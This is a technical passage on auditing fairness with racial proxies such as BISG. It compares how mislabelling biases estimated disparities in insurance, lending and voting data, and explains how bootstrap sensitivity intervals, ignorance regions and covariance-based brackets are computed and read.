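Black voters' premiums average $2.66 a month more than White voters' when race is self-reported. About 22% of the people labelled Black are White, which lowers that label's average to $2.08 above the true White average. About 11% of the people labelled White are Black, and they and the other mislabelled people raise that label's average by $0.37. The gap between the labels is therefore $1.71, about a third smaller than the gap by reported race.

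But the researchers measured a gap of $3.42 with the labels. The next table gives all the gaps from White voters, in dollars a month.

| Group | Reported race | Mixing alone | BIFSG labels | Error with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 | +29% |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 | −6% |
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 | −14% |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 | +16% |

Mixing alone would shrink every gap, but two of the four gaps are too large. Which members of a group get the wrong label must therefore be related to their premiums, contrary to the assumption behind the mixing formula.

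Xin and colleagues also prove that mislabelling always reduces the variation between groups under certain conditions, including that equal numbers are mislabelled in each direction between any two groups. They describe the flows between Black and White voters as "comparatively balanced", but 140,072 Black voters were labelled White and only 82,036 White voters were labelled Black. The proof therefore doesn't strictly apply to their data, although the mixing calculation does.

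### Errors that follow the neighbourhood

To find out where the errors occur, the researchers compared the number of people with each label with the true number in each of the 100 ZIP codes. In a ZIP code with the average racial mix, the labels produced 541 too few Black voters and 698 too many White ones. For every 100 Black voters above the number that the average mix implies, the error in the Black count rose by 22. The labels therefore undercount Black voters in most places but overcount them where they are most concentrated. (The paper defines the error with the opposite sign, but its results match its own table of labels only when read this way.)

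Controlling for the area's family income, poverty and unemployment reduced the figure from 22 to 18, so economic conditions account for a small part of the pattern. The corresponding figure for White voters fell from 18 to 13.

The labels inflate the Black premium gap because they select disproportionately from areas with many Black or many White residents. Black voters in areas with many Black residents had higher premiums than other Black voters, and White voters in areas with many White residents had lower premiums than other White voters. This selection doubles the gap from the $1.71 that mixing alone would give. Labelling errors remained somewhat correlated with premiums even after the researchers allowed for racial composition and economic conditions.

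Adding controls to the premium analysis itself did not remove the overstatement of the Black gap. With age and gender included, the gap was $2.55 by reported race and $3.26 by label. With the three economic measures added, it was $1.74 and $2.27, still a 31% overstatement. For the other groups, the controlled gaps by label were within about 5% of those by reported race.

Argyle and Barber (2024), in *Misclassification and Bias in Predictions of Individual Ethnicity from Administrative Records*, also show that BISG's errors correlate strongly with demographic and socioeconomic factors. In particular, BISG often labels minority residents of affluent neighbourhoods as White. This matters for audits because credit and health models often use information related to income. If such a model also makes more mistakes about these people, $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ will tend to have opposite signs.

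### What newer proxies change

Adding first names improves the proxy modestly. In a 2018 study of 279,000 mortgage applications, Ioan Voicu found that the correlation between the proxy probability of being Black and reporting as Black was 0.71 with BISG and 0.75 with BIFSG, which adds first names.

Machine learning produces larger gains for individuals. Chalavadi, Leitch and Pastor (2025), in *STRATA*, describe a proxy from their company, aequumAI, in which a neural network processes names letter by letter and combines them with 13 census measures of the neighbourhood. They tested it on 981,288 voters from Florida, Georgia and North Carolina who were not in the training data. It labelled 17.8% of non-White voters as White, compared with 28.0% for BISG, which could score only 90% of the voters. The researchers have retracted the BISG figure of 41.8% in an earlier version of the paper, which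 came from a different experiment.

The test also shows that an auditor can estimate group shares more accurately by keeping the probabilities than by assigning each voter a label. STRATA's labels overstated the White share of voters by 3.0 points and understated the "Other" share by 2.4, while its summed probabilities were within 0.5 points of the truth for every group. Chasalow and colleagues also found smaller errors with probabilities when they tested ordinary BISG in Florida. Labels overstated the White share by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2, while averaged probabilities understated the two shares by 1.4 and 0.8 points.

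BISG needs a table of how common each surname is in each group, which most countries and many ethnic groups lack. Chasalow and colleagues' own method, ℓBISG, starts instead from lists of up to 1,000 typical surnames per group, which a language model can write. A second model scores how closely every other name resembles each list, and the method sorts the names into clusters with similar scores. It then works out each cluster's racial make-up by comparing where the names occur with where the groups live.

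In voter files from Florida and North Carolina, ℓBISG identified White voters nearly as well as BISG did but was less accurate for Black and Asian voters. The list of Asian surnames was a weak point, since only 17% of the Florida voters with a name on it were Asian. For Black voters, both methods' probabilities differed from the observed shares by about 2 percentage points on average in Florida and 3 in North Carolina. ℓBISG makes audits possible for more groups, such as religious sects in Lebanon, but doesn't make them more accurate for the groups BISG already covers.

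A newer proxy doesn't necessarily give better estimates of a group's size in a particular place. *How should we proxy for race/ethnicity?* (2022) compares BISG with machine-learning methods on voter files from California, Florida, North Carolina and Georgia. Machine learning was consistently better at classifying individuals, but the two approaches had different biases in estimating the racial make-up of regions. Every method's performance also varied substantially between states, so an auditor can't simply apply an error measured in one state to another.

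### Why the studies disagree about direction

Much of the disagreement disappears once the studies are separated by how they used the proxy.

| Study | Outcome | Source of true group | Use of proxy | Estimated disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Mortgage approval | Applicants' reports | Labels | Too large for Black and Hispanic applicants |
| Chen and colleagues | Mortgage approval | Applicants' reports | Weights | Too small |
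| Greenwald and colleagues | Small-business loan approval | Images | Weights | 43% too small |
| McCartan and colleagues | Registration as a Democrat | Voter file | Weights | 56% too small |
| Xin and colleagues | Insurance premium | Voter file | Labels | 29% too large for Black voters, 14% too small for Asian voters |

Weighted estimates leave out differences between people with the same name and address, and in lending and voting these differences are usually in the same direction as the overall disparity. Estimates based on labels also include differences between areas, which inflate the disparity for a group that lives apart from others in areas with worse outcomes. This inflation is weaker for a group that lives more mixed with others, so the shrinkage from mislabelling can outweigh it. The results for Asian people in both the mortgage and the insurance data are consistent with this.

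The insurance study is a nearly pure case of the area effect. Its premiums don't depend on race once ZIP code, age and gender are known, much like those of the invented lender who treats neighbours equally. Calibrated weights should have given nearly the right answer, but the paper reports results only for labels. Labels probably also caused the overstatement in the early mortgage studies.

Chalavadi and colleagues compared loan forgiveness rates for White and Black borrowers across 108,560 pandemic loans to self-employed people and sole proprietors. By reported race, the rate was 0.143 percentage points lower for White borrowers. STRATA's probabilities gave a gap of 0.149 points, while its labels overstated the gap at 0.186 and BISG labels understated it at 0.080. But lenders had forgiven 99.5% of the loans, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that the ranking of the methods may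 be due to chance.

### From measured errors to an assumed range

The studies above measure either the proxy's overall accuracy (the AUC, the share of correct labels and the group totals) or the error in the estimated gap between groups for a single outcome. To audit false negative rates, an auditor needs the proxy's average error separately for false negatives and true positives. The voter-file tests by Elzayn and colleagues are closer to what the auditor needs because they concern gaps in error rates.

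Accurate totals are weak evidence that the cells are accurate, because errors in two cells can cancel in a total. Summed probabilities were off by at most 1.4 points for White and Black voters in Florida and by less than 0.5 points for every group in the STRATA test. STRATA's probabilities were also accurate within bands of neighbourhood income, with a typical error of 0.25 points. This too is limited evidence about an auditor's cells, because neighbourhood income is one of the model's inputs, whereas the cells depend on outcomes and predictions that the proxy does not use.

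The studies of a single outcome are more informative, because an approval rate also divides people into two cells, the approved and the refused. If the proxy is calibrated and there are two groups, the bias formula can be turned around to give the error in the first cell:

$$\nu\,\epsilon=p(1-p)\times\text{(estimated disparity}-\text{true disparity)}$$

Here $\nu$ is the overall rate, $p$ is the group's share of everyone, and the disparity is the group's rate minus the rate for everyone else.

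McCartan and colleagues' estimate of the gap in Democratic registration was 30.5 points too small. Suppose that roughly a quarter of the voters are Black, the rest are White, and 40% are registered as Democrats. Then $\epsilon$ is about −0.14 among Democrats and $\epsilon'$ is about +0.10 among everyone else. The true Black share of Democrats would be 51%, while the proxy estimate would be 36%. A range of ±0.05 would be far too narrow, even for this well-calibrated proxy.

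The figure for the small-business loans is very different. The estimated gap was about 0.9 points too small, and $p(1-p)$ can't exceed 0.25, so $\nu\epsilon$ is at most about 0.2% of all applicants in either direction. If lenders approved a fifth of the applications, $\epsilon$ would be about 1 point or less among the approved.

Both studies missed roughly half of the true disparity, yet their cell errors differ by more than a factor of ten. This is because $\epsilon$ grows with the gap between members and non-members who look alike to the proxy, and party registration differs by race far more than loan approval did. A range of ±0.05 could therefore be wider than necessary for one audit and too narrow for another that uses the same proxy. The auditor should base the range on how much the model's error rates might differ between members and non-members who look alike to the proxy, not on the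 proxy's accuracy.

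## How are plausible-mean and sensitivity intervals computed and read?

After the auditor has chosen a range for each error, Wastvedt and colleagues account for sampling error with the bootstrap, which imitates drawing new samples by resampling the test set. Each resample has as many people as the test set, picked at random with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. Each person keeps their own outcome, prediction and proxy probability.

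### The procedure

1. Choose the assumed ranges for $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$, and drop any pair outside the feasible range.
2. Draw a resample from the test set.
3. Calculate the overall rate $\nu$ and the group's weighted rate $\nu_W$ in the resample.
4. For each remaining pair $(\epsilon,\epsilon')$, calculate the bias from the formula and subtract it from $\nu_W$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, say 1,000.
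6. For each pair separately, average the corrected rates over all resamples and find their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.
7. Take the extremes over all pairs. The plausible-mean interval runs from the lowest average to the highest. The 95% sensitivity interval runs from the lowest 2.5th percentile to the highest 97.5th percentile.

Step 4 can produce a negative corrected number of members when a group is very small. This happens when a resample contains so few likely members that an allowed error exceeds the average proxy probability. Setting the range of allowed errors as a percentage of the average probability in each resample avoids this.

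### Subtracting the bias

Step 4 subtracts the bias from the weighted rate, whereas the preprint by Wastvedt and colleagues adds it. Their theorem defines the bias as the weighted rate minus the true rate, so subtracting it recovers the true rate. In the medical example with the true shares filled in, the weighted rate is 46.2% and the bias is −4.2 points. Subtracting the bias gives the true rate of 50.4%, while adding it gives 41.9%, which doubles the error.

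Adding the bias instead of subtracting it is an easy mistake to miss because it often doesn't change the interval. If $p$ is fixed and the error ranges are symmetric around zero, each pair of errors has an opposite pair that produces the opposite bias, so adding and subtracting give the same interval. For errors within ±0.05 and $p=26\%$, that interval is 36.8% to 55.5%. If $p$ is calculated from the errors, the biases run from −10.1 to +8.7 points, and adding them changes the interval from the correct 37.5–56.3% to 36.1–54.8%.

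Adding the bias instead of subtracting it is a serious mistake when the range is asymmetric. Suppose the auditor has reason to think the proxy understates group $a$ among the missed and overstates it among the caught, by up to 5 points each. Subtracting the bias gives a plausible-mean interval of 46.2% to 56.3%, which contains the true rate of 50.4%. Adding it gives 36.1% to 46.2%, which extends below the weighted estimate of 46.2% instead of above it and excludes the true rate.

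The sign could also matter in the researchers' own case study. Two of its five error settings come from observed differences between average proxy probabilities and true group shares, and these differences can be positive or negative.

In the version that Wastvedt and colleagues published in *Biometrics* in October 2024, the abstract names the modified BIFSG as the proxy in the case study, whereas the preprint's abstract names BISG. The published abstract does not include the correction formula. Auditors can check the sign in any version of the paper or any software by trying an example with a known answer. With the numbers above, a correct program returns 50.4%.

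### Why two pairs are enough

With $p$ fixed at 26%, the bias in the example is

$$\text{bias}=0.62\,\epsilon-1.24\,\epsilon'$$

The bias is highest at the largest $\epsilon$ and smallest $\epsilon'$, and lowest at the smallest $\epsilon$ and largest $\epsilon'$. Because the auditor subtracts the bias, the corrected rate is lowest when $(\epsilon, \epsilon')$ is (+0.05, −0.05) and highest when it is (−0.05, +0.05).

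The two coefficients vary between resamples, but neither changes sign, so the same pair gives the lowest rate in every resample. That pair therefore also has the lowest average and the lowest percentiles. Computing both intervals takes only two pairs, instead of the 121 in a grid from −5 to +5 in steps of one point.

The same corners remain extreme if $p$ is calculated from the errors, but not if the auditor knows $p$ and imposes the identity that links it to the errors. With $p=26\%$, that identity restricts the error pairs to a line segment. Its ends, (−0.05, +0.021) and (+0.05, −0.021), give the extreme rates of 51.9% and 40.4%.

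The ends of this segment also move between resamples. In a resample where the proxy implies a group share of 29% instead of 26%, the pair with the highest rate is about (−0.017, +0.05). An auditor who imposes a known $p$ should therefore find the lowest and highest rates within each resample before taking averages and percentiles of those extremes.

### The intervals in the example

Suppose both errors are within ±0.05, $p$ follows from them, and the corrected rate has a standard error of 2.5 points at both corners. The 95% limits are then 4.9 points on either side of the corrected rate.

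| $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon'$ | Members missed | Members caught | Corrected rate | 95% limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05 | −0.05 | 105 | 175 | 37.5% | 32.6–42.4% |
| −0.05 | +0.05 | 135 | 105 | 56.3% | 51.4–61.2% |

The plausible-mean interval is 37.5% to 56.3%, and the sensitivity interval is 32.6% to 61.2%.

The assumed standard error is realistic. In the version of the example with proxy probabilities of 80% and 5%, the usual large-sample approximation gives standard errors of 2.4 points at the lower corner and 2.8 at the upper one. They differ because the correction changes how much each person counts towards the group. With these standard errors, the sensitivity interval would be 32.8% to 61.7%.

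To bound the disparity, the auditor applies the opposite errors to everyone outside group $a$. Their rate is 195/720 (27.1%) when group $a$'s rate is 37.5%, and 165/760 (21.7%) when group $a$'s is 56.3%. The disparity is therefore between 10.4 and 34.5 percentage points.

The auditor should calculate the disparity within each resample so that its interval includes sampling error. In the version with probabilities of 80% and 5%, the large-sample approximation gives a sensitivity interval of about 5.5 to 40.1 points. Subtracting the opposite ends of the two groups' separate sensitivity intervals gives 2.7 to 42.7 points, which is too wide because it assumes that chance distorts both groups' rates as much as possible in the same sample.

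### Reading the two intervals

Wastvedt and colleagues plot the plausible-mean interval as a solid line and the sensitivity interval as error bars around it. The solid line shows the rates compatible with the assumed errors, ignoring sampling error. Rates near its middle are no more likely than rates near its ends, because the auditor has not assigned probabilities to the errors.

Comparing the widths of the two intervals shows whether more data would help. The sensitivity interval in the example is 28.6 points wide, of which 18.8 come from the assumed errors and 9.8 from sampling. With 100 times as many patients, the standard error would be 0.25 points and the interval would be 37.0% to 56.7%. Narrowing it much further would require better information about the proxy's errors.

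### When the interval contains the true rate

*Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) proves the coverage result that Wastvedt and colleagues rely on. The paper studies treatment effects when treatment was not randomly assigned. The analyst does not know how far unmeasured differences between people shift the odds of treatment, and so sets a limit on that shift.

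The argument carries over to proxy errors. For each pair of errors, the percentiles give an interval that would contain the true rate about 95% of the time if that pair were the right one. One pair is in fact right, although the auditor does not know which. If it is in the assumed range, its interval $[L_0,U_0]$ lies inside the sensitivity interval $[L,U]$. In large samples, therefore,

$$P(\nu(a)\in[L,U])\ \ge\ P(\nu(a)\in[L_0,U_0])\ \ge\ 1-\alpha$$

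where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. With equal error probabilities in the two tails, as here, Zhao and colleagues prove something stronger: the interval contains the whole set of rates compatible with the assumed range at least 95% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues instead find the lowest and highest estimates in each resample and then take percentiles of those extremes. They do this because their model allows infinitely many patterns of unmeasured difference, so they cannot calculate a separate interval for each. They show that this order never gives a narrower interval than taking percentiles first. Both orders give the same interval when the same two corners produce the lowest and highest estimates in every resample, as with proxy errors and no imposed value of $p$.

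The guarantee does not hold if the true pair is outside the assumed range. Suppose the true errors are −0.10 among the missed and +0.05 among the caught. Group $a$ then has 150 missed and 105 caught members, and its true rate is 58.8%. An auditor who assumes errors within ±0.05 would get a sensitivity interval that contains the true rate about 82% of the time with 1,000 patients, about 10% of the time with 10,000, and almost never with 100,000. Coverage falls because a larger sample shrinks the sampling margin, which in smaller samples is often wide enough to include the true rate despite the wrong assumption.

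The interval can contain the true rate even when the true pair of errors is outside the assumed range. For example, if the true errors are −0.05 and +0.01, the true rate is 50.4%. Assuming errors within ±0.03 excludes this pair, but the resulting plausible-mean interval of 40.8% to 52.0% still contains the true rate.

The argument also holds only if the auditor fixes the range independently of the test sample. *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding using Partial Correlations* (2023) discusses the corresponding problem in regression, where analysts may estimate a sensitivity parameter from the data they are analyzing. The estimate then varies from sample to sample, and an interval that treats it as fixed may not have the intended coverage.

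Contradictory assumptions can make an interval look precise. Suppose the auditor imposes a known $p$ of 30.5% while keeping both errors within ±0.05. Only a tiny part of the assumed error range is compatible with that share, so the plausible-mean interval is just 42.6% to 44.3%, compared with 40.4% to 51.9% at $p=26\%$. The narrower interval tells the auditor little more about the model, and more likely means that the assumed range or the value of $p$ is wrong. *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020) warns that misspecified models can produce misleadingly short intervals like this one, which it considers arguably worse than an empty interval because an empty interval at least shows that something is wrong.

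### Covering the rate or the whole set

If the assumed range is right, the sensitivity interval contains the true rate more often than its nominal 95%. Suppose the true errors are at the corner that gives 37.5%. The interval's upper end is then so far above the true rate that the interval misses only when its lower end is too high. This happens 2.5% of the time, so coverage is 97.5%. If both true errors are zero, coverage is almost 100%.

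Simulations in *Optimization-based Sensitivity Analysis* showed the same pattern at a 90% confidence level. Two types of bootstrap interval contained the whole set of possible values about 90% of the time, and the true value, which was at the lower end of the set, about 95% of the time.

In 2004 the economists Guido Imbens and Charles Manski proposed a shorter interval that contains the true value, rather than the whole set, with the stated probability. They replace the usual multiplier of 1.96 standard errors with a number $C$ that solves

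$$\Phi\left(C+\frac{w}{s}\right)-\Phi(-C)=1-\alpha$$

$w$ is the width of the interval before allowing for sampling error, $s$ is the larger of the standard errors at its two ends, and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. In the example, $w/s$ is 18.75/2.5 = 7.5, so the first term is practically 1 and $C$ is 1.645. The interval is 33.4% to 60.4%, about 1.6 points narrower than the sensitivity interval. If $w$ were zero, $C$ would be 1.96 and the result would be an ordinary confidence interval. $C$ falls quickly as $w$ grows, and is already 1.68 when $w$ equals $s$.

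Economists still use this interval, for example in *Microfoundations and the Causal Interpretation of Price-Exposure Designs* (2025). With a multiplier of 1.645, each end falls short of the set about 5% of the time, so the interval contains the whole set only about 90% of the time. *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025) gives the formula but incorrectly says that the interval contains the whole set with the stated probability.

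### Ignorance and uncertainty regions

*Ignorance and Uncertainty Regions as Inferential Tools in a Sensitivity Analysis* (Vansteelandt, Goetghebeur and colleagues, 2006) brings these intervals into one framework. The ignorance region is the set of values that the data and the assumed range allow. The paper defines three types of uncertainty region, which also account for sampling error. A strong region contains the whole ignorance region with the stated probability. A pointwise region contains each value in the ignorance region, and therefore the true value, with at least that probability. A weak region contains, on average, the stated percentage of the ignorance region.

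A study of 787 blood samples from pregnant women in Kenya illustrates the definitions. Of these samples, 52 tested positive for HIV, 699 tested negative and 36 had no usable result. If none of the 36 women had HIV, prevalence was 6.6%, and if all of them did, it was 11.2%. Physicians in the study considered 25% a safe overestimate of HIV prevalence among the women without results, which lowers the upper limit to 7.8%. Under that assumption, the 95% weak region is 5.87–8.99%, the pointwise region is 5.15–9.24% and the strong region is 4.87–9.50%.

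Applied to the medical example, with a standard error of 2.5 points at both ends, the definitions give these intervals:

| Interval | Property at the 95% level | Multiplier | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible-mean (estimated ignorance region) | No allowance for sampling error | 0 | 37.5–56.3% |
| Weak uncertainty region | Contains 95% of the set on average | 0.53 | 36.2–57.6% |
| Imbens–Manski (pointwise region) | Contains the true rate | 1.645 | 33.4–60.4% |
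| Sensitivity interval (strong region) | Contains the whole set | 1.96 | 32.6–61.2% |

The weak region is a poor choice for an audit because it covers the middle of the set better than the ends. If the true errors were at one of the corners, the weak region would contain the true rate only about 70% of the time. The other two intervals protect against that case. A strong region always meets the pointwise definition too, as *Nonparametric Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis of Treatment Effects* (2015) notes, though it is wider than that definition requires.

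Vansteelandt and colleagues checked all three types of region in 10,000 simulated datasets, each with 787 observations. Coverage, using each type's own definition, was 94.9% for strong regions, 94.8% for pointwise regions and 95.5% for weak regions. The pointwise regions were on average 7% shorter than the strong ones.

The choice between a pointwise and a strong region matters less than the range assumed for the errors. In the example, widening the range for both errors from ±0.05 to ±0.06 adds 3.8 points to the width of the plausible-mean interval, more than twice the amount by which the Imbens–Manski multiplier reduces it. The sensitivity interval suits readers who disagree about the errors, because it covers the rates for all allowed pairs of errors at once.

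### Where the names come from

The idea of reporting two intervals predates its use in fairness audits. In *Sensitivity analysis*, Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (2001) use data from Slovenia's independence plebiscite to show that comparing a couple of models for the missing answers can mislead. They instead combine the estimates from many models into regions of ignorance, and the corresponding confidence regions into regions of uncertainty.

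For their terminology, Wastvedt and colleagues cite Wolfson and Gilbert's *Statistical Identifiability and the Surrogate Endpoint Problem, with Application to Vaccine Trials* (2010). Wolfson and Gilbert examine whether a biological marker measured after vaccination can reliably predict the vaccine's effect on disease. They propose a sensitivity analysis because trial data alone cannot identify some of the risks involved.

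Vaccine researchers also report such pairs of intervals under the older names. *Stochastic Interventional Vaccine Efficacy and Principal Surrogate Analyses of Antibody Markers* analyses a trial of the COVID-19 vaccine mRNA-1273. For vaccinated people with low levels of one antibody, it estimates efficacy at 88% if its main assumption holds exactly, with an uncertainty interval of 81% to 92%. Under its widest sensitivity setting, the ignorance interval is 80% to 92% and the uncertainty interval is 70% to 95%.

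### Uncertainty that resampling leaves out

The bootstrap measures only the sampling error in the test set. If the auditor takes $p$ from a published study, every resample uses the same value, although the study has sampling error of its own.

The effect of uncertainty in $p$ depends on how the auditor uses it. Suppose the published estimate is 26% but the true value could be from 24.5% to 27.5%. If the auditor only uses $p$ as a fixed number in the bias formula, the largest correction in the example changes from 9.3 points to between 8.8 and 9.9. If the auditor also imposes the identity, the highest possible rate changes from 51.9% to between 49.1% and 55.1%. The auditor can repeat the analysis over a range of values for $p$, or draw a new value for each resample from a distribution that reflects the study's sampling error. If the auditor instead lets $p$ follow from the errors, no outside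 estimate is needed.

The resamples also reuse the same proxy probabilities, because BISG depends on census tables and there is no model to refit to the test set. Zhao and colleagues refit their model of treatment probabilities in every resample because they estimate it from the same data as the treatment effect. Any average error that the census tables cause in a cell is already part of $\epsilon$ or $\epsilon'$, so the assumed range has to be wide enough to include it. But if the auditor has used the test data to build or adjust the proxy, for instance by rescaling its probabilities to match known totals, they should repeat that step in every resample.

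## Which assumptions replace a hand-picked range?

The intervals in the previous section depend on ranges for $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ that the auditor picks by judgement. Other methods replace those ranges with an assumption about how the proxy's errors relate to one another, or about how surname and address relate to the outcome. People who know the subject may find such an assumption easier to judge than a range in percentage points, and auditors can sometimes test it on a small sample with known group membership.

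### A bound from the group's share

Suppose the auditor knows $p$, group $a$'s true share of the people with the condition. Wastvedt and colleagues prove that, under an assumption explained below, the bias of the weighted estimator satisfies

$$|\text{bias}|\le(1+\nu_W)\left|1-\frac{E[\pi h_1]}{E[\mathbf{1}(A=a)h_1]}\right|$$

For the false negative rate, the fraction is $p_W/p$, the share the proxy implies divided by the true share. The bound therefore does not require values for $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$.

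It follows from a line in the earlier derivation of the bias formula. Let $e=\nu\epsilon$ be the proxy's overcount of missed members, and let $t=p_W-p=\nu\epsilon+(1-\nu)\epsilon'$ be its overcount of all members with the condition. Both are proportions of everyone with the condition, and a negative value is an undercount. The bias is then

$$\text{bias}=\frac{e-\nu_W\,t}{p},\qquad\text{so}\qquad|\text{bias}|\le\frac{|e|+\nu_W|t|}{p}$$

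An auditor who knows $p$ can compute $t$ but not $e$. Wastvedt and colleagues assume that $|e|\le|t|$, so the miscount among the missed is no larger than the total miscount. Replacing $|e|$ with $|t|$ gives the bound $(1+\nu_W)|t|/p$.

The assumption holds whenever $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ have the same sign, because the two miscounts then add up to at least as much as either one alone. When the signs differ, it can hold only if the miscount among the caught involves at least twice as many people as the miscount among the missed.

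The medical example shows how the bound can miss bias when the assumption fails. Suppose a reliable study puts group $a$ at 26% of patients, the same share that the proxy implies. The bound is then zero, so the weighted rate of 46.2% appears correct. But if the group makes up 35% of missed patients and 22.1% of caught ones, it has 105 missed members and 155 caught ones. Its true rate is then 40.4%, and the bias is 5.8 points. The proxy overcounts the group by 15 among the missed and undercounts it by 15 among the caught. These errors cancel in the total, so $t$ is zero while $e$ is 0.015.

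Cases like this are common, because the total always matches if the proxy is calibrated among patients or rescaled to fit $p$. The bound is then zero no matter how large the bias is. A small bound is reassuring only if the auditor has a separate reason to believe the two errors have the same sign.

Wastvedt and colleagues also state the assumption as the average error having the same sign among missed patients as among all patients with the condition. They call the two versions equivalent, but the signs can match when the assumption fails. With $\epsilon=-0.05$ and $\epsilon'=+0.01$, the proxy understates the group by 5 points among missed patients and by 0.8 points among all patients with the condition. Both errors are negative, but $|e|$ is 0.015 and $|t|$ is only 0.008, so the assumption fails. The bound still happens to hold in this case, at 4.4 points against a bias of 4.2.

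The errors are most likely to share a sign when the proxy gives the wrong prevalence of the condition in the group. In the earlier example of a city's northern and southern halves, the condition was twice as common in group $a$ as among its neighbours. The proxy therefore understated the group's share of both missed and caught patients, and put its total at 210 patients instead of 300. The bound is 1.714 × 0.3, or 51.4 points, although the actual bias is 4.8 points.

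An auditor who is sure of the direction of both errors can get a much narrower range by counting. In the city, the proxy identified 150 missed and 60 caught members, and each of the 90 members it left out was either missed or caught. The group therefore has between 150 and 240 missed members, which gives a false negative rate of 50% to 80%. The theorem gives a range of 20% to 100% because taking absolute values discards the direction of the errors.

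Wastvedt and colleagues give the same explanation for why the bound is too loose for positive and negative predictive values. For these metrics, $e$ and $-\nu_Wt$ usually have opposite signs and largely cancel, but the bound adds their absolute values. Suppose a group's positive predictive value is 80%, and the proxy counts 200 of its 250 flagged members, leaving out the same fraction of true and false positives. The weighted estimate is exactly right, but the bound on its error is 1.8 × 0.2, or 36 percentage points.

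Errors in $p$ affect the bound directly. In the medical example, raising $p$ from 26% to 27.5% moves the bound from zero to 8 points. The researchers' simulations, covered in the next section, suggest that the bound is reasonably tight at the accuracy typical of BISG, but they all used the correct $p$.

### Two estimates that bracket the disparity

Elzayn and colleagues obtain a range for the disparity by calculating it in two ways from the same proxy probabilities. The first is the weighted estimate, and the second is the slope of a linear regression that predicts whether a person with the condition was missed (1 or 0) from their proxy probability.

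In the version of the medical example with two proxy values, the model missed 140 (50%) of the 280 patients with an 80% probability of group membership and 160 (22.2%) of the 720 patients with a 5% probability. The slope is the difference in these rates divided by the difference in probabilities, 27.8/0.75, which gives a disparity of 37.0 points. The weighted estimate is 21.8 points.

The estimates differ because they explain the same pattern in opposite ways. The weighted estimator assumes that, among people with the same proxy probability, members and non-members are equally likely to be missed. The regression assumes that, within each group, the proxy probability makes no difference. If $D$ is the true disparity, $F$ equals 1 for a missed person and 0 for a caught one, and $B$ equals 1 for members of group $a$ and 0 for everyone else, the estimates in a very large sample are

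$$D_W=D-\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(F,B\mid\pi)]}{\mathrm{Var}(B)},\qquad D_R=D+\frac{E[\mathrm{Cov}(F,\pi\mid B)]}{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}$$

All averages and variances are taken over people with the condition. The covariance in $D_W$ is positive if members are missed more often than non-members with the same proxy probability. The covariance in $D_R$ is positive if, within a group, people with higher proxy probabilities are missed more often. When both are positive, the weighted estimate is too low and the regression estimate too high, so the true disparity lies between them. When both are negative, the true disparity still lies between them, but the weighted estimate is too high and the regression estimate too low.

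In the earlier case, the model misses members 10 points more often than non-members at each proxy value. The true miss rate is 49.2% for group $a$ and 23.3% for everyone else, a disparity of 25.9 points. Within each group, the model also misses people with a proxy value of 80% more often than those with 5%. Both covariances are positive, and the true disparity lies between 21.8 and 37.0 points.

The bracket fails if the model does worst on the members to whom the proxy assigns the lowest probabilities of membership. This happens at the earlier upper limit of 50.9 points, well above both estimates, where the model misses all 36 members whose probability is 5%. The model misses members more often than non-members at each proxy value, but within each group it now misses people with low probabilities more often than those with high ones, so the covariances have opposite signs.

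The weighted estimate is always a shrunken version of the regression estimate:

$$D_W=D_R\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\pi)}{E[\pi](1-E[\pi])}$$

In the example, the factor is 0.59. Since the factor can't be negative, the two estimates always have the same sign, and only sampling error can bring zero into the bracket. In a large sample, the bracket will therefore nearly always indicate the disparity's sign, but that sign is only as reliable as the assumption about the covariances.

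### Testing the signs with a small labelled sample

An auditor who knows the true group of some people can calculate both covariances for those people, and both estimates from the full data. To allow for sampling error, Elzayn and colleagues use the outer ends of the two estimates' confidence intervals as the limits.

The theorem requires the proxy to be calibrated among the people in the metric's denominator. If it is not, the auditor can also use the labelled sample to correct it. Elzayn and colleagues suggest regressing true membership on $\pi$ in that sample and using the predictions as the new probabilities. For predictive values, the auditor may have to repeat the regression for every model, because each model flags different people.

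Establishing even the sign of the covariance between membership and being missed can take many labels. In the example with a 10-point gap, the auditor would need about 1,050 randomly chosen labelled patients before a typical 95% confidence interval for that covariance excluded zero. Calculating the disparity directly from those patients would give a margin of about ±6.6 points, and that 13-point interval is slightly narrower than the bracket. A 20-point gap would need about a quarter as many labels, which would make the bracket more worthwhile.

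The bracket has a clearer advantage when the labelled people are not a random sample. A direct estimate from volunteers, or from voters in one state, may be far from the disparity in the whole population. The signs of the covariances are more likely than their sizes to be the same in the whole population, although the auditor still has to assume that the signs match.

### Voters, defendants and taxpayers

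Elzayn and colleagues tested the bracket on voter files from six southern states that record race. In each state they trained a model to predict who voted in the 2016 general election, using age, gender, and measures of income, education and housing. They audited it on 150,000 voters, using the recorded race of only 1,500 of them. The proxy was BISG with first names added, and the audit compared Black voters with everyone else on selection rates, false positive rates and true positive rates.

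In all 18 comparisons, the range contained the true disparity once it included sampling error. The ranges were on average 3.8 times, and at most 5.5 times, narrower than the limits of Kallus and colleagues described earlier. Those limits consistently ran from −50 to +50 points, so they never showed the direction of the disparity. But they use no labels, while the ranges used 1,500. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the ranges improve on an estimate from the labels alone.

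The gain was smaller for data from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts and parole officers use to predict reoffending. The researchers trained their own model on these data and audited it on 1,226 people, half of them with known race. The ranges again contained the true disparities and were 1.7 times narrower on average.

The researchers can also make the covariances share a sign when they train a new model, by adding this as a constraint on the labelled sample. They trained models for Florida with four limits on each of the three disparities. On average over ten trials, the models met the limit on new data in all 12 cases. Training with a fairness constraint on the labelled voters alone met none of the 12 limits. One rival method met one limit, and another met none.

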